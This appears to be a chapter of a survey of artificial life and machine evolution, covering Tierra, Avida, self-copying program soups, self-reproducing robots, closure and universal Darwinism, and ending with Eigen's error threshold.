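Few people followed up this work. The subject got its name and a community of researchers only in 1987, when Christopher Langton, the designer of the self-copying loop, organised a workshop on "artificial life" at Los Alamos in New Mexico. Artificial life is the study of lifelike processes in software, hardware or chemistry made by people. Langton wanted biology to cover "life as it could be" as well as life as it is. All known organisms seem to share one ancestor, so biologists cannot tell which features common to these organisms are necessary for any life and which are accidents of history. Thomas Ray also complains,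 in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, that biology has only one instance of life to study.

Langton proposed making further examples from the bottom up. A researcher would specify simple parts and rules for how neighbouring parts affect each other, then see whether anything lifelike appeared without a plan for the whole. His own loop reproduced in this way, but it only made identical copies of itself.

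### Tierra

Ray, an ecologist who had studied tropical forests, built Tierra (Spanish for "earth"), a system in which self-copying programs could mutate and still work. He published the first results in 1991. Random changes break most ordinary programs, partly because such programs refer to places in memory by exact numbers. Ray invented a language of 32 instructions in which a program instead searches for the nearest code that matches a given pattern, much as a molecule in a cell finds one that fits it.

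He started with a single program of 80 instructions, which he wrote himself and called the ancestor. It located its own beginning and end, calculated its length, reserved a free block of memory, copied itself there one instruction at a time and released the copy as a separate program. The memory held 60,000 instructions, and when it filled up, a routine called the reaper deleted programs, starting with the oldest and moving those that made errors closer to the front of the queue. The system occasionally flipped a bit at random, and nobody chose which programs did well.

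Parasites soon appeared. One common type had only 45 instructions and no copying code of its own, so it ran a neighbour's. Parasites multiplied until hosts became scarce, and then declined. Some hosts evolved resistance. Others caused parasites that ran their code to spend their own computing time copying the host.

Programs also became much shorter. The shortest program that could reproduce without a host had 22 instructions and copied itself nearly six times as fast as the ancestor. In another lineage, programs copied three instructions on each pass through a loop instead of one, a technique that human programmers also use to save time.

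Ray (1995) hoped for something like the Cambrian explosion, the burst of new animal forms about 540 million years ago, but it did not happen. In his standard runs every program got the same amount of computing time and could use it only to copy itself, so extra instructions mostly slowed copying. Programs could still gain by exploiting or resisting their neighbours, and for a while they did, but once they were short and fast, the changes became minor. Spiegelman's RNA molecules had likewise lost most of their length when they only had to be copied. Ray thought a richer environment would help, and later proposed letting Tierra spread across the internet.

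### Avida and the simpler steps

Charles Ofria, Chris Adami and Titus Brown began developing Avida in 1993. Its programs also copy themselves and mutate, but they get extra computing time for doing calculations, which lets them make more copies. Selection can therefore favor more complicated programs. In "The Evolutionary Origin of Complex Features" (2003), the biologist Richard Lenski, with Ofria, Adami and the philosopher Robert Pennock, used Avida to test how a complex ability evolves.

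The ability was a calculation called EQU, in which a program reads two strings of 32 ones and zeros, compares them place by place, and outputs a 1 wherever they match. The language had only one logical operation, NAND, which gives 0 if both inputs are 1 and otherwise gives 1. A program needs at least five NANDs to perform EQU, and the shortest program for it that the researchers could write by hand had 19 instructions.

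In the main experiment, the researchers rewarded nine calculations, with larger rewards for harder ones. Performing either of the two easiest doubled the computing time a program received, while performing EQU multiplied it by 32. EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. When they ran another 50 populations in which only EQU earned a reward, it evolved in none of them, a difference far too large to be due to chance. No particular simpler calculation was essential, so populations could reach EQU by different routes.

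Some of the routes to EQU included mutations that reduced fitness. In one run that the researchers traced step by step, the mutation just before the one that produced EQU cut the program's fitness by more than half, yet EQU depended on it. The program reproduced just often enough for the next mutation to turn the loss into a large gain.

Avida therefore shows that random changes and selection can build a complex ability without Barricelli's symbiosis. Butler, who had denied that selection could build anything from chance variations, would have had difficulty explaining this result. But the experimenters decided what to reward and by how much, and their rewards rose in convenient steps. They can reply that nature often provides such steps, since a patch of light-sensitive skin is useful before there is an eye. The complex ability evolved in none of the 50 populations without these steps, so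 whether an environment provides them matters and has to be checked case by case.

### Farmer and Belin's forecast

While Ray was building Tierra, the physicist J. Doyne Farmer and the lawyer Alletta Belin predicted in "Artificial Life: The Coming Evolution" (1990) that a new class of organisms would probably emerge within fifty to a hundred years, between 2040 and 2090. The organisms would be alive by any reasonable definition, and although people would design the first ones, they would then reproduce and evolve into something else.

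Farmer and Belin expected this evolution to be very fast, because the organisms' reproduction would be at least partly under conscious control. Improvements made during one generation could be passed directly to the next, as in Lamarck's theory. They considered computer viruses an early sign, and warned that artificial organisms could be either a disaster or humanity's most beautiful creation.

The predicted date was a judgement, and how hard the prediction is to fulfil depends on what counts as "alive". If reproducing and evolving is enough, the prediction had already come true when it was made, because Barricelli's numbers did both in 1953.

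### Alive or only simulated?

Ray said he meant to "synthesize rather than simulate life". Langton similarly held that the parts of an artificial organism are artificial but that its behaviour can be as genuine as an animal's. Researchers call this position strong artificial life. The weak version treats the programs only as models of living things.

Barricelli was more careful. He wrote that his symbioorganisms were not alive in the usual sense of the word, but denied that they were models, "not any more than living organisms are models". He thought it pointless to ask whether they were living until somebody had defined the term. Almost forty years later, in the thesis *From Artificial Evolution to Artificial Life*, Taylor (1999) still found no adequate definition and concentrated on open-ended evolution instead.

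The main objection is that a simulation lacks the properties of the thing it simulates. The philosopher John Searle, writing about minds in 1980, pointed out that a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't get anyone wet. In 1989 the theoretical biologist Howard Pattee made the related argument that a simulation of life manipulates symbols that stand for an organism, whereas a real organism has to work in the physical world. The programs in Tierra don't find food or build bodies, and people supply their electricity.

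Searle's example of a simulated storm, which produces no rain, applies less well to copying, because when a program copies itself, the computer's memory really does contain a second copy. The copies vary and compete for real memory, so the selection is real too. The example fits metabolism better, since "energy" in such a program is usually just a number. Tierra's programs therefore evolve in the full sense but don't do much of what else living things do. Whether to call them alive depends on whether evolution or those other activities matter more, but the answer doesn't affect how the programs will behave.

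### Evolution that does not settle down

Open-ended evolution is evolution that keeps producing new and more complex forms. Life on Earth has apparently done this for billions of years. A computer cannot run forever, so researchers have to judge from a finite run whether new forms would keep appearing.

Mark Bedau, Norman Packard and their colleagues devised the best-known measure of unbounded evolution in the 1990s. They give every component of the population, such as a gene or a whole type of program, a counter that goes up for as long as the component persists. Useful components should build up high counts, but some components last by luck. The researchers therefore also run a "shadow" population with the same numbers of births and deaths, in which chance decides which members reproduce. They treat a component as an adaptation only if it clearly outlasts those in the shadow population.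 Evolution is unbounded on this measure if new adaptations keep arriving and either the variety of components or their average count keeps growing.

When Bedau, Packard and Emile Snyder applied the test in 1998, the fossil record passed and Echo, a simulated ecosystem, did not. In 2001 Alastair Channon reported that his system Geb had passed. But a pass does not show that anything is becoming more complex, because a stream of new but equally simple creatures can also score well.

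Chance makes it hard to judge a system by one run. In *Replaying the Tape*, Taylor and Hallam ran an artificial evolutionary system 19 times, changing only the random numbers. They tracked each run with 12 measures and compared every run with every other.

"Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models" (2024), by Akarsh Kumar and colleagues, describes a newer method that uses AI to look for novelty. A neural network trained on images and text turns each picture of a simulation into a list of numbers, and the method searches for rules that keep producing pictures whose numbers are far from those of all earlier pictures. It found cellular automata that score about as well as the Game of Life, a grid world that produces endlessly varied patterns. The score measures how much the pictures differ by the network's numbers, not whether anything in them is adapting.

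Evolution in these programs levels off for several reasons. Barricelli's rings stopped changing because mutations came only from collisions, which ceased when one variety took over. In Tierra mutations continued, but organisms gained little from anything except copying themselves quickly. Avida rewards organisms for nine calculations, and they can exhaust that list or any other that the experimenter writes in advance. To avoid this, the organisms would have to create new opportunities for each other, as trees did for the animals that climb them. Parasites and hosts do so to some extent, but in Tierra their contest produced only a few kinds of tricks.

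Barricelli came to a similar view. In his last paper on the subject, in 1987, he proposed letting organisms evolve parts such as membranes to control their surroundings, instead of playing a game chosen for them. He was 75 and left the programming to others.

A ring of 512 numbers is also tiny compared with an ocean of bacteria, and a larger world might keep evolving for longer. Some apparent plateaus may only be slowdowns, so a run that looks finished may still be evolving. In a separate experiment, Lenski has kept bacteria in an unchanging environment since 1988, and after 50,000 generations they were still getting fitter, though more and more slowly. But bacteria that grow a little faster are not a new form of life, and nobody has yet built a program that clearly keeps producing new forms as nature does.

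### Self-copying code from random programs

Ray and the makers of Avida wrote their first self-copying programs by hand. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), a team mostly from Google, asked whether such programs could arise without a designer. They filled a "soup" with 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 random bytes. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions. The computer repeatedly picks two programs at random, joins them end to end, runs the result and separates the halves again, without rewarding programs for anything they do. Since the instructions can move and alter bytes, each program can rewrite itself and its partner.

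Little seems to happen for a long time. Then, in some runs, a program appears that copies itself over its partner, and its copies fill the soup. One such program read the same forwards and backwards, so it worked even though it copied itself in reverse. Self-copying programs took over within about 16,000 rounds in 40% of 1,000 runs, and did so about as often without random mutation.

The team also checked whether the successful programs had been there from the start. When they added one hand-written self-copying program to a random soup, self-copying programs took over within 128 rounds in 22% of runs. Without the addition, this happened in only 3 runs in 1,000. The researchers concluded that self-copying programs arise mostly because programs modify themselves and each other.

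This doesn't happen in every language. SUBLEQ has a single instruction, and the shortest self-copying program the team could write in it took 60 bytes. They designed a variant that needed only 25. Billions of runs of random programs produced no self-copying program in either version, although a hand-written one spread readily. Length is a plausible explanation, because each extra byte that must have exactly the right value makes such a program 256 times less likely to arise by chance.

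In *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), two of the same researchers and three others cast doubt on the 2024 explanation of how self-copying programs arise. They used a better test for self-copying, in which they ran each candidate program against random partners, passed the copy on through five rounds and checked whether most of its bytes survived. The test let them detect the first self-copying program even if it died out before spreading. Using a slightly different version of the language, they compared the soup with programs made entirely at random.

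| Source of new programs | Average number tested before one copies itself |
|---|---|
| Programs interacting in the soup | 5,000,000 |
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Random bytes, as common as in a soup just before a takeover | 1,700,000 |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 counted as an instruction | 94,000 |

The soup is about six times as efficient as a search through completely random bytes. But random programs do better than the soup if they contain more instructions, and giving each byte an even chance of being an instruction is enough. Including the value 64 helps further because it can set the copying positions exactly one program apart. By these counts, the last method is about 53 times as efficient as the soup, although the paper gives a figure of 25. These searches had help from a person who knew which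 bytes are instructions, but the result still undermines the idea that interaction between programs is an especially good way to discover self-copying. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) notes that the computer scientist John Koza had also found self-copying programs by random search, in the language Lisp.

A self-copying program still needs interaction to spread, because it can spread only by overwriting other programs. Knierim and colleagues tested this by cancelling any interaction that joined too many separately copied pieces of code. Self-copying programs still appeared, but they no longer took over the soup.

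Some of the 2024 experiments kept running after self-copying programs had taken over the soup. Among Forth programs on a two-dimensional grid, several kinds of self-copying program were still competing after 20,000 steps. In a world made of one long string of code, the programs kept changing but mostly stayed similar to the first successful ones. Getting programs to copy themselves has proved much easier than getting them to keep evolving into something new.

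## Physical machines that evolve or copy themselves

A program can copy itself in a fraction of a second because it only has to write to memory that already exists. A machine made of wood or metal needs parts, which someone or something has to make, deliver and join together. Some engineers have built machines that assemble more of their own kind, usually as exact copies. Others have evolved robot designs and used separate equipment to build the robots. Both approaches have worked on a small scale, but nobody has yet built a population of machines that evolve by reproducing themselves.

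In 1967 the German computer pioneer Konrad Zuse used the word *Rahmen* (frame) for everything a self-copying system needs from outside, such as energy, finished parts, tools and instructions. *More Recent Developments*, a chapter of Taylor and Dorin's history, explains that he thought a machine's autonomy depended on how complicated its frame had to be. This is a useful way to compare self-copying machines, the earliest of which needed a lot from their frames.

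### Blocks and trains

The British geneticist Lionel Penrose wanted to show how simple the first reproducing things on Earth could have been. In 1957 he and his son Roger, later a famous mathematical physicist, published a design with only two types of block, A and B. According to Freitas and Merkle's *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), the blocks were cut from plywood or hard rubber and slid along a track but could not pass each other. When Penrose shook the track, single blocks collided without ever joining. But if he put in an A and a B already hooked together, the pair tilted the loose blocks that struck it, and these then hooked together.

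An A block and a B block can hook together as AB or BA. *From Idea to Reality* notes that a seed of either type produced only its own type until the loose blocks ran out. The pairs therefore inherited one small piece of information. They had no way to mutate, and nothing obvious in the design gave either type an advantage, so selection had nothing to act on. Penrose's later models copied longer chains, roughly as cells copy DNA. He argued that such chains could mutate and undergo natural selection, but he did not get them to do either. The *Montreal Gazette* nevertheless called the implications "a little terrifying".

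Homer Jacobson, a chemist at Brooklyn College, used a model railway in 1958 to demonstrate a machine that copies itself. His "organism" was an A car coupled to a B car on a siding. The A car held the assembly instructions, in a mechanism inspired by the punch card, and the B car could detect passing cars and switch the points. The pair diverted one A car and one B car from the loose cars circulating on the main track onto the next siding, where they formed a second pair.

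Every A car already carried the instructions, so the parent did not copy them. If Jacobson had altered the instructions in one parent, its offspring would still have had the original ones, so his trains could not pass on a mutation. He described versions that would copy the punch card or have several offspring, but they were too complicated to build. He also conceded that living things are complex assemblies of simple parts, whereas his models were simple assemblies of complex parts.

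### Plans for metal plants and a lunar factory

In 1956 the American mathematician Edward Moore proposed "artificial living plants", machines that would extract materials from air, water and soil, make their own parts using sunlight, and assemble copies of themselves. People would harvest them for their materials. Moore expected the chemistry to be the hardest problem. He also reasoned that the plants would have to be small or thin, because a machine's need for energy grows with its mass, while the sunlight it catches grows only with its surface area.

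He considered the plants worth building only if their number doubled faster than money at compound interest, which takes about 14 years to double at 5% a year. He thought the project might take five to ten years and $50–70 million if all went well, or decades and hundreds of millions if it didn't. He advised against letting the plants evolve, in case they took on "undesirable characteristics". Preventing this would be difficult, because machines that copy their own instructions for many generations will sometimes copy them wrongly. Each plant would need a reliable way to detect an altered copy and stop it from reproducing.

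In a 1980 NASA study, which Hogan drew on for his novel, a team led by Richard Laing planned to apply the idea on the Moon. They would land a "seed" of about 100 tonnes that would mine the lunar soil and build more factories like itself. They thought 90% to 96% of each new factory could come from the Moon. The rest, including electronics and precision parts, would come from Earth.

Even a small remainder adds up when the number of factories doubles. Suppose it doubles every year and each new factory needs 4 tonnes of parts from Earth. After ten years, people would have shipped more than 4,000 tonnes for 1,023 new factories, about forty times the weight of the original seed. The growth would continue only while people kept paying for the rockets.

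The NASA team also saw a difficulty with Moore's advice. They suggested that any machine able to reproduce in rough, unfamiliar surroundings would probably need some ability to reprogram itself, which could lead to unplanned changes. NASA did not take the project forward. Zuse had started to build an automatic assembly machine as the first step towards a self-copying workshop, but he abandoned it in 1974, apparently before it worked.

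### Cubes, printers and frog cells

At Cornell University, a robot made of four cubes built a copy of itself, as Zykov, Mytilinaios and Adams reported in *Self-reproducing machines* (2005). Each cube was about 10 centimetres across and could swivel along a diagonal, so a stack of them could bend. *Researchers build a robot that can reproduce* (2005), the university's account, describes how the stack bent over, set its top cube on the table, then picked up more cubes from "feeding stations" and added them. A stack can't reach over another of its own height, so the unfinished copy helped by standing itself up. The process took about two and a half minutes.

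The experimenters kept the feeding stations filled, and the table supplied the power. According to the science journalist Weiss, each cube held a microprocessor, a motor and electromagnets. Each cube also contained the complete program for replication, so the new robot, like Jacobson's trains, got its instructions from its parts rather than from its parent. The robot copied an arrangement of four cubes, with no heritable variation, and the demonstration ran for one generation.

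The group later used artificial evolution to design some of its self-copying machines. *Evolved and Designed Self-Reproducing Modular Robotics* (Zykov, Mytilinaios and colleagues, 2007) describes both these machines and others that people designed. But if a machine copies itself exactly, its descendants do not evolve, even if artificial evolution produced the original design.

The Cornell robot also needed each cube to be in a known place. *Machines making other machines* (2005) reports that engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked how a machine could copy itself correctly if its parts turned up at random. They built electromechanical units that drifted on a cushion of air, and a short string of them assembled a matching string. The order of the units passed from the old string to the new one, so this system did copy information, though every unit was again ready-made.

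RepRap is a 3D printer that the engineer Adrian Bowyer began developing at the University of Bath in 2005. It builds objects from layers of melted plastic and can print roughly half the parts for another RepRap, such as brackets and fittings, not counting nuts and bolts. People buy the motors, metal rods and electronics and assemble the machine. In 2008, soon after it was assembled, the first copy printed a part for a third machine.

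RepRap is therefore a case of assisted reproduction, as Bowyer intended. He compared the printer to a flower and its owners to insects, which get useful goods instead of nectar. Butler had made a similar comparison with clover and bees. By 2011 Bowyer and his colleagues estimated that people had built about 4,500 of the machines in two and a half years. Owners could change and share the design files, so useful variations spread and were inherited through the files rather than through individual printers.

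Many cheap descendants of RepRap contain few printed parts, because factories can make metal and moulded plastic parts faster. The lineage has thus partly lost its ability to copy itself, which suggests that most buyers were selecting for printers that worked well at a low price and did not much care whether a printer could make another.

In 2021 Sam Kriegman, Douglas Blackiston, Michael Levin and Josh Bongard reported a copying system made of living cells. Cells taken from frog embryos formed spheres of about 3,000 cells, with tiny beating hairs that let them swim. In a dish of loose frog cells, the spheres pushed the cells into piles, and the larger piles developed into new swimming spheres. The researchers supplied fresh cells for each generation, and the process usually stopped after one or two generations.

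Kriegman and his colleagues then used an evolutionary program to search for a better body shape in simulation. It found a C shape that gathered loose cells more effectively, and clumps the team cut into this shape started lines that lasted up to four generations. But their offspring were round, so the copies made in the dish did not inherit the shape that had evolved in the computer. The clumps also had little difficult work to do in copying themselves, since each cell already had everything it needed to live and stick to its neighbours.

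### Evolving a robot and printing it

Evolving a robot's design is easier than getting a robot to reproduce, because the evolution can run on a computer. Lipson and Pollack (2000), in *Automatic design and manufacture of robotic lifeforms*, evolved robots from bars, motors that change a bar's length, and artificial neurons that control the motors. They started with 200 empty designs. Their program picked designs in proportion to how far they travelled in a simulation, then copied them and added, removed or changed parts. Each altered copy replaced a randomly chosen design.

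A run lasted 300 to 600 generations and tested about 100,000 robots. Several tens of generations usually passed before any robot moved, because movement requires at least a neuron with a changing signal and a connection to a bar. Some of the successful robots were symmetrical, although the experiment did not require symmetry. Lipson and Pollack suggest that symmetrical robots travel in straighter lines and so get further.

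When they ran the program on several processors at once, they noticed that it also favoured simple robots, because these finished their tests sooner and so reproduced sooner. This was a small, unintended example of selection for rapid reproduction inside a breeding programme, much like the shortening of programs in Tierra.

A 3D printer then made the bodies of three of the robots, taking between 12 and 22 hours for each, and people snapped in the motors. The designs passed on variations for hundreds of generations, but the printed robots had no offspring and their performance did not affect the evolution. Lipson and Pollack called the whole arrangement a "primitive replicating robot", but that overstates what it did, since it could not make its own printer, computer or motors.

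### The gap between simulation and reality

Lipson and Pollack measured how far each of their three robots travelled in simulation and on a real surface. The real distances below are adjusted for the smaller size of the printed robots.

| Robot | Simulated distance | Real distance |
|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 38.5 cm | 38.4 cm |
| Arrow | 59.6 cm | 22.5 cm |
| Pusher | 85.1 cm | 23.4 cm |

All three machines moved as the simulation had predicted, but the arrow and the pusher slipped because the simulation had modelled friction inaccurately. This reversed the ranking of the pusher and the tetrahedron. In simulation the pusher travelled more than twice as far as the tetrahedron, so selection would strongly favour it, but on a real surface the tetrahedron went about 64% further.

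Roboticists call this mismatch the reality gap. Evolution tends to make it worse, because selection favors any design that scores well in the simulator, including designs that exploit the simulator's errors. If the simulated floor has too much friction, for example, robots that depend on that friction will multiply. Breeders face the same problem when their tests don't quite measure the traits they want.

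Simulations still differ from reality in ways that affect the results. In *Robot metabolism* (2025), Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues compared four robot shapes made of the same motorised bars, on a gentle slope and in a modern physics simulator. Relative to its size, the tetrahedron covered the least ground per crawling step in simulation but the most on real carpet. The real robot's connectors sank into the carpet, which helped it, whereas the simulated floor was hard and smooth. A better simulator would help, but engineers must first know which real-world details matter.

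Another solution is to build and test every robot. In *Morphological Evolution of Physical Robots through Model-Free Phenotype Development* (2015), Brodbeck, Hauser and Iida used a robotic arm, which they called the mother robot, to glue together small robots from wooden and motorised cubes. Each robot had a "genome" of one to five genes. Each gene specified which cube the arm should pick up, how to turn it, where to attach it and how its motor should move. A camera measured the finished robot's speed. The fastest designs passed to the next generation unchanged, and the program mutated or combined others to fill the remaining places.

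The arm built 500 robots. According to the University of Cambridge, where Iida worked, there were five experiments, each with generations of ten robots, and the fastest robots in the last generation moved about twice as fast as the fastest in the first. This improvement was made without a simulator, but any search that keeps its best designs will tend to improve on its first ten, so the doubling alone doesn't show how efficient evolution was.

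The variation in these designs was inherited, but the robots did not reproduce. The mother robot that built them stayed the same throughout. People supplied the cubes, took the tested robots apart and cleaned off the glue. The arm's gripper could not hold a robot heavier than 550 grams, so no design could evolve to have more than three motorised cubes.

Building every robot is also slow. Five hundred robots are far fewer than the 100,000 that Lipson and Pollack tested in a single simulated run. Eiben (2021) recounts in *Real-World Robot Evolution* that people needed days or weeks to build each generation in an earlier project with swimming robot fish. He considers this slowness one of the main obstacles, since evolution in hardware has to make progress with very few trials.

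The Autonomous Robot Evolution project, in which Eiben took part, tried to automate the building of more capable robots with sensors. Its RoboFab was designed to print a plastic skeleton for each new robot and attach ready-made "organs", such as wheels and sensors, without human help. The designs could inherit changes in both body and control. But the engineers found that automatic assembly imposed limits that had not shown up in simulation. For instance, a simulated body might move well but leave no room for the assembly arm to fit a wheel.

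If a robot inherits an extra leg, the control program from its parents may also have no instructions for moving it. Eiben therefore wants each new robot to have an "infancy" in which it learns to use its body, and to reproduce only if it then passes a test. In 2021 he wrote that nobody had yet built a complete system like this. Existing systems mostly produced simple robots without sensors, and he called physical versions of these robots practically useless.

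### Robots that take in parts

At Columbia University, Wyder and colleagues tested motorised bars designed for robots that grow. Each bar, called a Truss Link, extends from 28 to 43 centimetres and has a magnet at each end that can attach to other links at almost any angle. In the main experiment, six separate links joined into a triangle and a three-pointed star. The triangle then absorbed the star, and the resulting flat robot crawled off a ledge and folded itself into a tetrahedron. The tetrahedron then picked up a seventh link and used it as a walking stick, which made it about two-thirds faster downhill.

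Columbia Engineering's *Robots that Grow by Consuming Other Robots* presents the work as a step towards self-sustaining robot ecologies, but it is an early one. In every physical experiment, a person controlled the links from a keyboard, and the robots grew by adding finished robot parts that cost more than $200 each. A robot replaced a link that had run out of power, but it could not recharge the old link or make a new one.

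The team simulated 2,000 runs in which the links moved at random for 20 minutes, to find out whether they could assemble without a skilled operator. The flat robot appeared in 44.3% of the runs, partly because the links started in convenient positions. The tetrahedron appeared in none, though Wyder and colleagues argue that it would with enough runs. They may be right, but the result suggests that the chance in any one run is less than about 1 in 600.

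One of their experiments comes closer to reproduction. A tetrahedron with a walking stick stood on a slotted platform, reached down and lifted a triangle and a star from below until they could join into another tetrahedron. After much adjustment of the equipment, this worked in three out of ten attempts. The first tetrahedron supplied lifting force but no instructions, so there was no heritable variation, and the new tetrahedron did not help build a third.

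### Why no machine makes all its own parts

To reproduce without help from human industry, a machine would need what engineers call closure. *The Next Evolution*, the last chapter of Taylor and Dorin's history, divides this into production closure, the ability to make all its components, and material closure, the ability to collect all the raw materials from its surroundings. Full physical closure requires both. None of the machines described here has come near it, although the frog cells, being alive, inherited much of what engineers would have to invent.

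Von Neumann's logical scheme assumes a supply of parts, so it does not solve this problem. Making real parts requires other parts and tools. A printer that makes its own motors, for example, needs copper wire, magnets and bearings. Making the wire requires a machine that draws metal through a hole, and that machine has components too. The system must also be able to make each new tool, and it reaches closure only when the list of things it must make stops growing.

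Computer chips make the list much longer. A chip factory needs extremely pure silicon, many other chemicals, almost dust-free rooms and machines that print patterns with light. A plastic printer accurate to a tenth of a millimetre is more than a thousand times too coarse for the features on a modern chip. Eiben notes that printers cannot make good motors or logic boards, so even the most automated robot evolution uses prefabricated ones.

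Engineers can shorten the list by using fewer types of part. In 2017, Will Langford and colleagues proposed a set of thirteen, covering structure, flexible joints, electronics and movement, but those parts still have to be made. Alex Ellery, who designs self-copying machines for the Moon, has concentrated on printing motors from lunar materials and sees "no fundamental hurdles". In 2013, Philip Metzger and colleagues proposed starting with lunar machines that can make only some of their own parts, operating them from Earth, and adding abilities until they need no imports. These plans are reasonable, but the last few imports will probably be the hardest to replace.

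Closure is clearly possible on a large enough scale. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* points out that American factories together already make every kind of machinery they contain. This is close to Butler's reply that a complicated machine is a city or society. The example also shows how large the smallest complete system might have to be, though a purpose-built one could leave out everything factories make for people. Freitas and Merkle are willing to call such an economy self-replicating even if humans control it. By the definition used here, its reproduction is assisted, since it would stop without its workers.

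There has also been little commercial reason to pursue closure. Someone who wants a hundred robots can buy motors and chips from specialised factories, which make them better and more cheaply than a machine that has to make everything could. Moore's test of compound interest is therefore hard to pass on Earth. The case for closure is stronger on the Moon, where imported parts have to travel by rocket.

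The lack of closure is also a safeguard. Taylor and Dorin warn that even very simple evolving machines could threaten life on Earth by competing with it for matter, energy and space, but only machines that can feed and build themselves could do this. Freitas and Merkle suggest keeping people in control of either the instructions or the raw materials of any self-copying machine, and want the law to prohibit designs that are not inherently safe. At present, people have that control without any law because the machines need chips they cannot make themselves.

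## Universal Darwinism: the claim that selection works in any material

In 1960 the American psychologist Donald Campbell argued that creative thinking works much like natural selection. Someone with a new problem tries ideas without knowing which will work, keeps those that pass some test and drops the rest. Campbell called this "blind variation and selective retention", and thought that every real gain in knowledge depended on it, from an animal finding its way around an obstacle to a new scientific theory.

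Campbell called a search "blind" if it proceeds the same way wherever its target is, so a blind search need not be random. A radar beam, for example, is blind because it sweeps the horizon in the same regular pattern wherever the ships are. Campbell knew that people often take shortcuts and try the most likely answer first, but he argued that such shortcuts rely on knowledge that somebody, or some ancestor, originally gained by blind trial.

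His theory was an early form of universal Darwinism, the thesis that natural selection explains adaptation wherever its conditions hold, in biology or outside it. If true, the thesis would give a general reason why machines could evolve, whatever they are made of.

### Replicators and interactors

In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), Dawkins argued that all life, even life based on silicon or electronic circuits, would evolve because some replicators survive better than others. A replicator is anything that gives rise to copies of itself and whose structure influences how many copies there are. Genes are the familiar example. Dawkins proposed a second, the meme, which is a piece of culture, such as a tune, that people pick up from one another. *Memes*, the chapter that introduced the word, reports a colleague's remark that a fertile meme parasitises a brain much as a virus parasitises a cell.

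Dawkins went further in "Universal Darwinism" (1983), arguing that natural selection is the only known process that could produce complicated adaptations on any planet. He thought Lamarck's alternative would fail even where creatures inherited acquired traits, because use does not improve every organ the way exercise enlarges a muscle. Looking at things, for example, does not make the lens of an eye clearer.

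Machines fit this stronger claim badly. A watch is a complicated adaptation, but a watchmaker designed it. Its design can be traced back to selection through the watchmaker's evolved brain, but that selection took place among the watchmaker's ancestors, not among watches. Anyone who wants to show that machines evolve therefore needs the more modest claim that selection operates wherever its conditions hold.

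The philosopher David Hull made the thesis easier to apply. Biologists had been arguing about whether selection acts on genes or on whole animals, and *The Replicator in Retrospect* (Godfrey-Smith, 2000) credits Hull with separating two roles that both sides had confused. A replicator passes on its structure largely intact, while an interactor interacts with its environment as a whole. The interactor's success or failure makes some replicators more common than others. When a bird eats a pale moth and misses a dark one, the moths are the interactors and their genes are the replicators.

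Hull's distinction between replicators and interactors works well for machines. In von Neumann's scheme, the description is the replicator and the working parts are the interactor. In RepRap, these are the design file and the printer. The distinction also explains why a printer can be part of an evolving population even if it never prints another printer.

### Selection as an algorithm

In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea*, Dennett (1995) described natural selection as an algorithm, a procedure that reliably gives a certain kind of result when followed. Long division, for example, has steps simple enough for a machine to perform, and it works equally well in pencil, neon lights or skywriting. Dennett called this last feature substrate neutrality. For evolution, it means that selection depends on how a population is organised, not on what its members are made of.

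An algorithm's result need not be interesting, and Dennett illustrates this with tournaments. If 1,024 people enter a knockout competition in tossing coins, somebody is certain to win ten tosses in a row but is no more likely than anyone else to win the next one. A tennis tournament has the same structure, but its winner tends to be a good player because better players usually win their matches. If the game changed from tennis to chess to golf between rounds, the winner might not be very good at any of them.

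Selection among machines can fail to improve them for the same reasons. Coin-tossing corresponds to drift, and the changing games correspond to a market where buyers want something different every year, so there may be too little time for any one quality to build up.

Dennett's substrate neutrality has a condition, which is that the material must allow one to follow the steps of a procedure exactly. Long division in skywriting goes wrong if the wind blows away the first digits before the pilot has finished. Similarly, natural selection works in a material only if the material can hold a pattern long enough to be copied, and some materials do this far better than others.

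### From "machines can evolve" to "machines do evolve"

The general argument for machine evolution has four steps:

1. A population that meets certain conditions will tend to evolve by natural selection.
2. Those conditions do not mention any material.
3. Machines can meet them.
4. So machines can evolve by natural selection.

The argument depends mostly on its third step. A definition of selection that mentions no material doesn't prove that selection works in every material, just as the definition of a boat mentions no material, though nobody can build a seaworthy one out of sugar. Tierra and Avida show that selection works in computer programs. Nothing known rules out a self-reproducing, evolving population of metal and plastic machines, though nobody has built one.

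Even if all four steps are right, they show only that machines can evolve. To show that machines do evolve, one must also show that some actual population of them meets the conditions. Dennett divides Darwin's book in the same way, into a short logical argument that a certain process would have a certain outcome and hundreds of pages of evidence that the process had taken place.

The Scottish naturalist Patrick Matthew had published the logical part in 1831, in an appendix to a book on timber for warships. He regarded natural selection as an axiom that only needed to be pointed out. Dennett compares such a bare argument to the advice to buy low and sell high. The advice can't fail, but investors learn whether they have bought low or sold high only when it is too late to act.

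### The error threshold

One of the conditions can be given a number. In 1971 the German chemist Manfred Eigen worked out how accurate copying must be for selection to preserve a message of a given length. Suppose the message has L symbols and each symbol has a chance u of coming out wrong. The chance that a whole copy is perfect is then (1 − u) multiplied by itself L times. Suppose also that the correct message leaves s copies for every one that a faulty version leaves. Selection can maintain the correct message only if its perfect copies outnumber the copies of its rivals:

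s × (1 − u)^L > 1, which is roughly L < ln(s) / u.

With an error rate of 1 in 1,000 and a twofold advantage, the limit on message length is ln 2 divided by 0.001, or about 690 symbols. A message of 600 symbols has a 55% chance of being copied without error, so it leaves about 1.1 perfect copies for each copy of a rival and persists. At 800 symbols the chance falls to 45%, so the message leaves only 0.9 perfect copies and gradually disappears among its own mutants. By the same rule, the better boat design in the harbour, which got three copies for every two of its rival, dies out if fewer than two-thirds of its copies are accurate.

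| Errors per symbol | 10% advantage | Twofold advantage | Tenfold advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 95 symbols | 690 symbols | 2,300 symbols |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9,500 | 69,000 | 230,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 950,000 | 6.9 million | 23 million |

The maximum message length depends much more on copying accuracy than on selective advantage. It grows a hundredfold if copying becomes a hundred times more accurate, but only a little more than triples if the advantage rises from twofold to tenfold.

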